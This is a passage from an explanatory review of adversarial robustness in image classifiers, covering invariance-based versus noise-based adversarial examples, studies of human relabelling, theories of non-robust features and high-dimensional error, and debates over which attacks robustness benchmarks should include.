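The next table compares two kinds of accuracy for four models. "Usual attack" is accuracy under PGD, measured against the original label. "Relabelled digits" is how often the model agreed with people on automated examples that people had given a new label. Binary-ABS is a defence that works with black-and-white versions of the digits.

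| Model | Usual attack, 0.3 | Relabelled digits, 0.3 | Usual attack, 0.4 | Relabelled digits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained on L2 noise | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Trained on L-infinity noise of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two models that best withstood the usual attack at a budget of 0.3 agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits. However, people relabelled only about 20 digits at that budget, and even the ordinary network was wrong on two thirds of them. The L0 attack gave a similar result with more than twice as many relabelled digits. The ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of them, and the five robust models on 27% to 58%.

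Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with different L-infinity budgets. As the budget grew, the networks' labels matched people's less often, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Robustness hardly extended beyond the training budget, but excessive invariance did. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it did worse than an ordinary network on digits that people had relabelled after changes of up to 0.3.

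They also tested a model with certified robustness. For 87% of the MNIST test digits, a proof guaranteed that no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 would alter the model's correct answer. The model kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples. It agreed with people on 63% of them according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to the introduction. It agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 hand-made examples.

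We would expect these two results from a model that never changed its answer, because people had relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which is wrong for the relabelled digits. An ordinary network did much better in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023), where it agreed with people on 80% of 100 hand-made digits from Tramèr and colleagues.

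### Why overly robust models still score well

The certified model did well on ordinary test digits, although a model that ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 should do badly on them. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how datasets are made. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset lacks the in-between pictures on which the model fails.

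A clean dataset can also make a feature look more useful than it is. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor clue in general to whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects it. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature overly robust if it predicts the label within the dataset and withstands large changes, but people do not use it to decide what a picture shows. Non-robust features also predict the label, but small changes can reverse them.

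Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the true class z is 1 or −1. The first number in each picture, x₁, equals z/2, and people judge the class by its sign alone. The second number, x₂, equals z with probability

(1 + 1/k)/2

and −z otherwise. The remaining numbers are weak clues that small noise can reverse. In the world at large, k is high. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Collecting and cleaning the data removes unusual pictures and brings k close to 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

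An attacker needs a change of just over 0.5 to reverse the sign of x₁, but at least 1 to reverse x₂. Under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.99, a model that relies on x₁ fails, while one that relies only on x₂ keeps its accuracy of about 95%. Robust training with this budget therefore favours x₂. But the same attacker can always reverse x₁, which changes the true label, and leave x₂ unchanged. The x₂ model is then always wrong about the true label.

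A developer who knows that x₂ should not matter can defend against this by randomising x₂ in the training data, which makes it useless as a clue. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues did something similar by slightly rotating and shifting each training digit before adding PGD noise. As the noise budget grew, the networks became less robust to the combined attack. That is desirable at large budgets, where some attacked digits actually look like another digit.

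The networks trained this way agreed with people on relabelled digits more often than networks trained on noise alone, but with large noise budgets they still did worse than an ordinary network. Rotations and shifts break only some of the false clues, and the developer has to know in advance which changes should not matter.

### Do the small budgets for photographs avoid the problem?

An L-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is 10 to 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues argue that photographs pose the same problem, which is less apparent only because no model yet withstands such large changes. They cite studies in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Some researchers had already tried to train CIFAR-10 models to withstand 32/255. None of these examples shows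 a conflict at 8/255.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) gave a reason to think that smaller budgets are safe in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the L-infinity distance from every training picture to the nearest one with a different label. The table shows the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures from SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet.

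| Data | Budget they considered typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to any change smaller than r by returning the class of the nearest picture. A picture changed by less than r is still within r of its original and more than r from every picture of another class. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between pictures of different classes is about 27/255, well above the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust models lose accuracy because of current training methods and that this loss is not inevitable.

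In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) support this for tasks with two classes. They compare a robust classifier's boundary between the classes with that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate. They prove that the greatest distance between the two boundaries grows at most in proportion to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes boundary is. Cutting ε to a quarter therefore cuts this limit to a quarter or a half. We cannot work out from the growth rate alone how large the distance is for photographs at ε = 8/255.

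Neither result rules out excessive invariance, because both depend on the pictures a dataset is likely to contain, and people can recognise many others. Half the smallest distance between MNIST digits with different labels is 0.369, so a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on the dataset's own digits with a budget of 0.3. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label of about a quarter of digits within that budget. That classifier would give all of these changed digits their original labels, which are now wrong. To find out whether 8/255 is small enough to preserve the true label, researchers have to show the attacked photographs to people.

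### A ceiling for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10. They wanted to know why models could classify nearly all ordinary pictures correctly but only about 70% under attack at 8/255. They adversarially trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it is

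loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D the number of training pictures. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but slowly. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large. The last term, 0.48, would remain even with unlimited data and computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts this loss into accuracy:

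accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, the predicted ceiling. A different formula the researchers fitted to the same kind of data predicts a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

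Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the current record. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The team judged a picture valid if one person chose the original label with high confidence or if at least two of the four raters chose it. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

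In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had drawn, for instance, a dog's features onto a horse. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The close match is partly luck, because the ceiling is uncertain. The attack caused only some of the human errors. The raters had misread more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, which is unsurprising for photographs 32 pixels wide. The panel was also small, with three colleagues, and the study would be worth repeating with outside raters.

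Even so, the study is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change the true label of a photograph. It does not show that the best CIFAR-10 models are already too invariant, because on the pictures that looked like another class, the network's predictions changed just as people's answers did. The benchmark counted these new predictions as errors, so to score 100%, a network would have to keep classifying a picture as a horse when people see a dog. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

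The problem may grow as networks become more robust. Most invisible changes don't affect a robust network's output, so an attacker has to alter features that also matter to people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes found with robust networks can strongly and precisely change the category people see, while changes found with ordinary networks cannot. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this happens on high-resolution ImageNet pictures as well as tiny ones.

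The attacks used in adversarial training can also change an image's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that, after an attack like those used in training, people might take for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still label it "horse". They did not measure how common such pictures are, so their study doesn't show how much these pictures affect what a network learns.

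### Training against both failures

Training on wrongly labelled pictures may cause excessive invariance, so Rauter and colleagues tested on MNIST whether training on correctly labelled ones would fix it. They made 500 invariance-based examples with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, and ten people labelled them. The table shows accuracy on ordinary digits, on digits attacked with PGD at a budget of 0.3, and on the 100 hand-made digits.

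| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD, 0.3 | Hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD noise | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD noise, then invariance-based examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of example together worked better than training on one after the other. Compared with training on PGD noise alone, joint training raised accuracy on the hand-made digits by 13 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 10. The ordinary network was still the most accurate on the hand-made digits. Against an attacker who uses both kinds of example, the jointly trained network has the highest overall accuracy when 43% to 90% of the attacker's examples are invariance-based.

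Rauter and colleagues also tried the labels that the algorithm had assigned to its own images, many of which people disagreed with. Training an ordinary network further on these labels cut its accuracy on ordinary digits to 7.9%. A developer who wants to train this way therefore needs people to label the examples. The study used only 500 examples and one small network, and its results fluctuated during training, so it is unclear how much additional human labels would help.

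Other methods avoid new labels by changing what the network learns from attacked pictures. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) points out that ordinary adversarial training pushes a network to respond identically to a picture and its attacked version. Its method adds a loss term that encourages the response to change gradually as the perturbation grows. The network should still give the right label, but it no longer has to respond identically to both pictures. The method is meant to recover some of the accuracy that robust networks lose, not to recognise when the true label has changed.

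At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, some changes alter what people see and others do not. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) therefore try to align the network's predictions with the oracle's during training. They report better robustness than earlier defences at both 16/255 and 8/255. At 16/255, however, higher robust accuracy is not always an improvement, because if the test keeps the original labels, the answer "horse" still counts as correct after a change has made the horse look like a dog.

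## What does each kind of failure say about what models have learned?

A robust model that still answers "horse" after a picture has been changed so that people see a dog ignores something it should use. An ordinary model that changes its answer because of invisible noise may instead be using patterns that people don't see. This is the best-known explanation of norm-bounded failures. Some researchers think these failures are ordinary errors, which lie close to every picture because pictures have thousands of dimensions. Others think the noise takes a picture outside the range of images that the model has learned to handle. Researchers developed all of these explanations for small pixel changes, and the explanations fit rotations less well.

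### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace norm-bounded failures to non-robust features. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

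E[y·f(x)] > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst change δ within the budget:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, so it does not make a network rely more on a dog's ears than on a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. An attacker can then reverse the texture without changing the ears.

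To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training picture, and use a small norm-bounded attack to make the network return that class.
3. Label the attacked picture with the wrong class. To a person, it looks like an unaltered picture with a mistaken label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and labels only.
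5. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They chose the wrong classes in two ways. The first was to pick them at random, so a picture's visible content had nothing to do with its label, and a network that learned only from that content would do no better than guessing. The second was to give each class a fixed wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "frog". A network that learned from visible content would then call the test dogs frogs and score close to zero.

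| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network had never trained on a picture of a dog labelled "dog", yet it recognised many dogs. The attack must therefore have added patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs.

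This would also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

In a companion experiment, they altered the training pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with limited robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The paper found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, so removing these from the data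 is harder than it first seemed.

### Replies and counterexamples

The journal Distill published several replies to the experiment with wrong labels. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack also adds faint traces of robust features. When the labels are random, even a faint trace of a dog's shape could help a network learn what "dog" means. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random wrong labels but 6.8%, below chance, with fixed ones. Some of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels may therefore come from robust features, so the 43.7% with fixed labels is better evidence for non-robust ones.

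*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack that contains no useful features. It pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks, trained from different random starting points, on the correct one. The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255. The last two columns give results for a new network trained on attacked pictures with fixed wrong labels.

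| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools another network | Gives the correct label | Gives the fixed wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fools its target model almost as often as PGD does, but a new network trained on the resulting images learns nothing about the correct labels. It learns from the visible content instead and labels dogs as frogs. Even a network trained on PGD images follows the visible content more often than the hidden patterns, so the strength of the original result depends on the details of the attack.

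Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He generated all-black and all-white pictures with slight pixel noise and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

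*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply from the team behind the original experiment, accepts that such "bugs" exist but maintains that fixing them would not be enough, because other adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label. It also answers Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one. The experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying the old one's internal settings. If it copies the old network's features, those features must occur in real pictures, or they would not help on the test set.

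The disagreement is now mostly about how common each type is. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network and checked whether four others, trained identically from different random starting points, also reacted to the attacked picture. They counted the attack as a bug if the other networks barely reacted. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that were bugs by their loosest criterion.

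| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost all successful attacks on the ordinary network use patterns that the other networks also respond to. With very small budgets, most attacks exploit a quirk of one network. Such quirks also account for over a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255. The method assumes that whatever the networks have in common comes from the data, but networks of the same design could also share a weakness caused by that design.

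Medical images, like everyday photographs, contain useful non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same kind of test to five sets of medical images. To a specialist, the images made for this test would look unchanged but have the wrong diagnosis, while a network could still learn from patterns the specialist can't see.

A model may not be making a mistake when it uses such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that they are useful for prediction, and that people may miss them because human perception is limited. On this view, the model has learned something true about the data. Relying on these patterns is still unsafe if an attacker can alter them without anyone noticing.

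### Ordinary errors in many dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain, without referring to features, why adversarial examples are so close to the original images. Classifiers make some mistakes on images with a lot of random noise, and the researchers use this to calculate how close the nearest mistake must be.

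Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from a picture. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate under noise is therefore

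μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If an attacker spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the image, each value would move by only about 1/255.

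Ford and colleagues found that most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this relationship, even though real boundaries are not flat. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could use any wrong label found one at 0.024, so a prediction based on a single wrong class can miss much closer errors.

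They also used a theorem that does not require a flat boundary. It guarantees that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. The guarantee covers only noisy pictures, so a network can become robust around clean pictures without getting better at noisy ones, as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network did.

This explanation uses the network's errors under noise to predict how far away the nearest mistake should be. Its main weakness is that it doesn't explain why the network makes those errors or which patterns it uses. It is therefore compatible with non-robust features, and doesn't replace them as an explanation of what a new network learns from attacked pictures.

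Recent studies support the idea that the number of input dimensions plays a role in adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compared image sets at different resolutions. In one set, the mean squared pixel change in untargeted attacks fell by a factor of about 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) considers networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any adversarial examples they have can't come from learned features.

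Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blame the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random static, changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then measured how many independent directions these pictures varied in, using the participation ratio

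(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. The "cat" pictures of an ordinary network varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real pictures of one class varied in about 10. If a class region fills nearly every direction, any picture is likely to be close to it, and a small change is enough to reach it.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, though the regions still had about 250 dimensions in the most robust networks. Static turned into a recognisable animal only for a few classes in the most robust networks.

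This correlation may be partly built into the method. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confidently label static "cat", so the pictures are still almost pure static, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which the pictures have in common. The high dimension could therefore be a consequence of fragility as much as its cause. The experiment still shows that an ordinary network can be confident that a picture is a cat when it barely resembles one.

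### Attacks on and off the set of realistic images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images form a thin set called the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) argues that norm-bounded attacks produce images outside this set. It also claims that attacks that stay within the set find generalisation errors, which are ordinary mistakes on images the data could have contained.

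To test this, they needed a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, so they wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly rotates, shifts, slants and resizes each one. A short list of numbers determines every picture. After attacking a picture within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, they searched for the closest picture the program could have drawn with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the picture almost straight off the manifold.

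For an on-manifold attack, the list of numbers was changed and the program drew a picture from the new list. Networks trained on more pictures of the same kind, from 250 up to 40,000, made fewer ordinary errors, and on-manifold attacks succeeded against them less often. The extra data hardly changed the success of norm-bounded attacks, except against networks that had undergone adversarial training.

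The evidence is weaker for real images, where nobody knows the exact manifold. Stutz and colleagues approximated it with image generators and found a less clear link between ordinary errors and on-manifold attacks for pictures of clothing than for handwritten characters.

Their result also seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. If noise points straight off the manifold, it's hard to see how it could contain patterns typical of real dogs. Nakkiran suggests that the gradient has one part along the manifold, which carries features, and another that points away from it. A change could then be nearly perpendicular to the manifold and still contain enough of a useful pattern for a new network to learn from.

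Rotations are on the manifold in Stutz and colleagues' dataset because the program that generates it rotates letters by up to 90° in either direction. Training on the most harmful transformations also reduced the networks' ordinary errors, especially when they had few training pictures. For photographs, whether a rotation is on the manifold depends on how people took them. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't normally contain pictures tilted by 30° with black corners.

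This distinction may explain why Yang and colleagues' training against rotations and shifts improved accuracy on unaltered pictures of house numbers, which naturally vary in angle, but not on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. A rotated picture can therefore be off the manifold of a particular dataset even though anyone could take it by tilting a camera, whereas adversarial noise has no such everyday source.

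### Does fragility to noise matter without an attacker?

An attacker has to search for harmful norm-bounded noise, because random noise of the same size does far less damage. The need for a search is not enough to show that these failures reveal a reliance on signals people don't use, or that they have little bearing on ordinary use. An attacker would also have to search for the changes that fool Nakkiran's black-and-white classifier, even though its data contained no fragile signals. Better evidence for such a reliance is that networks can learn correct labels from attacked pictures, and this evidence is strongest at budgets where bugs are rare.

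There is evidence that these failures matter in ordinary use. Ford and colleagues connect them to errors under larger random noise, which can occur without an attacker. They also found that an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% after those pictures were saved as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, and the compression wasn't chosen to fool the network.

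Robustness to small pixel changes is a poor guide to overall everyday reliability. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training improved a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with random noise and blur, but lowered it from 86% to 55% under the most severe contrast change. Developers who need a model to work in fog or poor contrast have to test those conditions directly.

Relying on non-robust features may also make a model less accurate in a new setting, even without an attack. For example, a hospital's classifier could lose accuracy if it depends on faint patterns that a new scanner doesn't reproduce. The experiments with wrong labels make this plausible but did not test it.

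### Do spatial failures show missing invariances?

Spatial failures seem more relevant to ordinary use because random search is enough to find them. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, ordinary networks clearly lacked the invariance people expect. Aliasing and photographers' habits are plausible causes.

But most of the accuracy loss in those experiments came from searching for the worst transformation. A single random transformation caused about 35% as much loss as the full grid search on CIFAR-10, and about 28% as much on ImageNet. The random angles were also spread evenly up to 30°, while real photographs are probably much closer to level. The figures therefore overstate how often a tilt would cause an error in ordinary use.

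One-pixel shifts are better evidence that the problem matters even without an attacker, because nobody chooses an object's position in a frame to the exact pixel. Azulay and Weiss found that such shifts often changed the predictions of the networks they tested, even without a search for harmful shifts.

A network can also handle small rotations well and still be vulnerable to noise. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, then attacked it with PGD at 16/255. When they randomly altered the attacked pictures in the same ways, the network still gave the attacker's label for 95.1% of them. The patterns that PGD had added survived the alterations, as a real feature such as a dog's ears would. When the attacks were built with Nakkiran's method instead, the network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the pictures.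 Training a network to ignore small rotations therefore removes some bugs but leaves the useful, fragile patterns in place.

### How people respond to the same changes

Adversarial noise can also influence people, which suggests that at least some of the patterns networks rely on matter to human vision too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used attacks that transferred strongly between vision models, and adapted the models to match the early stages of human vision. The resulting images influenced the answers of people who had only a limited time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an effect on people. Shifting people's choices is a much weaker effect than making a model confidently call an elephant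 a clock.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people can guess how a network will label adversarial images, even ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes how much this means. It found that people often made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of answers. With better controls, agreement between people and networks fell nearly to chance. Guessing a network's label is also a different task from naming what one sees, so these results don't settle whether subtle noise affects human perception.

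People aren't fully invariant to rotation either, and find faces, for example, harder to recognise upside down. A fair test of spatial robustness should therefore use angles at which people still recognise the object easily. They usually can when an ordinary photograph is tilted by 30°, which is well within the range where the classifiers of 2017 failed.

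## Which attacks should a robustness test include?

In most robustness tests, the attacker is given a photograph and may change its pixels only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is a poor test of security, because real attackers rarely need to make their changes invisible and often choose their own starting picture. Several researchers who work on norm-bounded attacks agree, but value the test for other reasons.

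### What real attackers do

Suppose someone wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid for it. The website automatically compares each stream with the copyrighted one and shuts down any that match. The pirate has to change the video enough to avoid a match but keep the fight watchable. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording filmed off a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such tricks.

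Cropping a frame and enlarging it to its original size moves nearly every edge, so the change far exceeds the usual norm budgets. A copyright filter could withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still fail to match the cropped frame.

Papers on norm-bounded defences only occasionally mention a real-world threat, and Gilmer and colleagues found an easier attack for most of the threats mentioned. For example, instead of altering a stop sign so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but because a person may review the photograph, the driver would do better to hide the number from people too, for instance with fake mud or a retractable cover.

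Records of actual attacks support this argument. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For example, it reports that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

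Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing website detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. The samples exclude pages that fooled the detector completely, so the count may miss more sophisticated attacks.

### Attackers who change nothing

An attacker may not have to alter a picture. In the test set attack, as Gilmer and colleagues call it, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences against norm-bounded attacks often make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassified 6.4% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model misclassified 0.5%. An attacker submitting random test pictures would therefore need about 16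 tries on average against the robust model and 200 against the ordinary one.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about what this implies. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM, for example, finds an error in one step for most images if the model is undefended. In his view, developers should choose a model by estimating the conditions it will face, including how often attackers will be present.

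If a share p of the inputs comes from a norm-bounded attacker, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 99.5% and presumably a robust accuracy close to zero. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it is the better choice if p, the fraction of the time an attacker is present, is above about 7.3%. For the ImageNet models in the same comparison, the threshold is about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an older defence, which was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

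This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers make small pixel changes. A developer choosing a filter that will face cropped videos would instead need each model's accuracy on cropped videos.

### Why researchers still use norm budgets

With a norm budget, a program can score an attack without people having to label each picture. Research teams can compare their results if they use the same budget. A certified defence also needs an exactly defined set of changes, because its guarantee must specify which changes it covers.

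According to Gilmer and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used the budget as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. They found little evidence that solutions had done so. They tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which withstands L-infinity changes of 0.3, with changes that leave the digit itself alone. Altering only background pixels reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

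Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark showed that norm-bounded training helps against some attacks that a network was not trained on. But a good score against norm-bounded attacks is weak evidence of robustness to very different attacks.

A bad score is much stronger evidence than a good one. An attacker who may submit any picture may submit one with invisible noise, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against an unrestricted attacker. Catherine Olsson, who helped design a contest for unrestricted attacks, made a similar argument in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She called small changes a proof of concept, because they prove that a system is unsafe if its safety requires a classifier that never makes obvious mistakes.

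Nicholas Carlini, another designer of the contest, takes a similar view in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He doesn't expect anyone to attack a real system by making it mistake a cat for guacamole, but he thinks such images point to a fundamental weakness in machine learning. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes robustness to small changes as a toy problem on which progress has been slow. If researchers haven't solved it after a decade, they are unlikely to have solved the general problem.

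### A contest without a norm budget

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge was an attempt to test the general problem directly. Brown and Olsson announced it for Google in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018), and Brown and colleagues proposed the rules. They made the task easy for defenders by choosing two classes that people can tell apart at once, birds and bicycles. A model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could submit a new photograph, a computer rendering, a montage or the output of an image generator.

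At least three people would judge each submitted picture. It would count only if all of them were certain that it showed either a bird or a bicycle, but not both, and if the object was real, completely visible and large in the frame. An attacker would break a model by submitting just one such picture that the model confidently mislabeled.

To qualify, a model had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, and could abstain on the rest. It also had to withstand every adversarial picture submitted before the model entered. Attackers would receive the complete model and its code.

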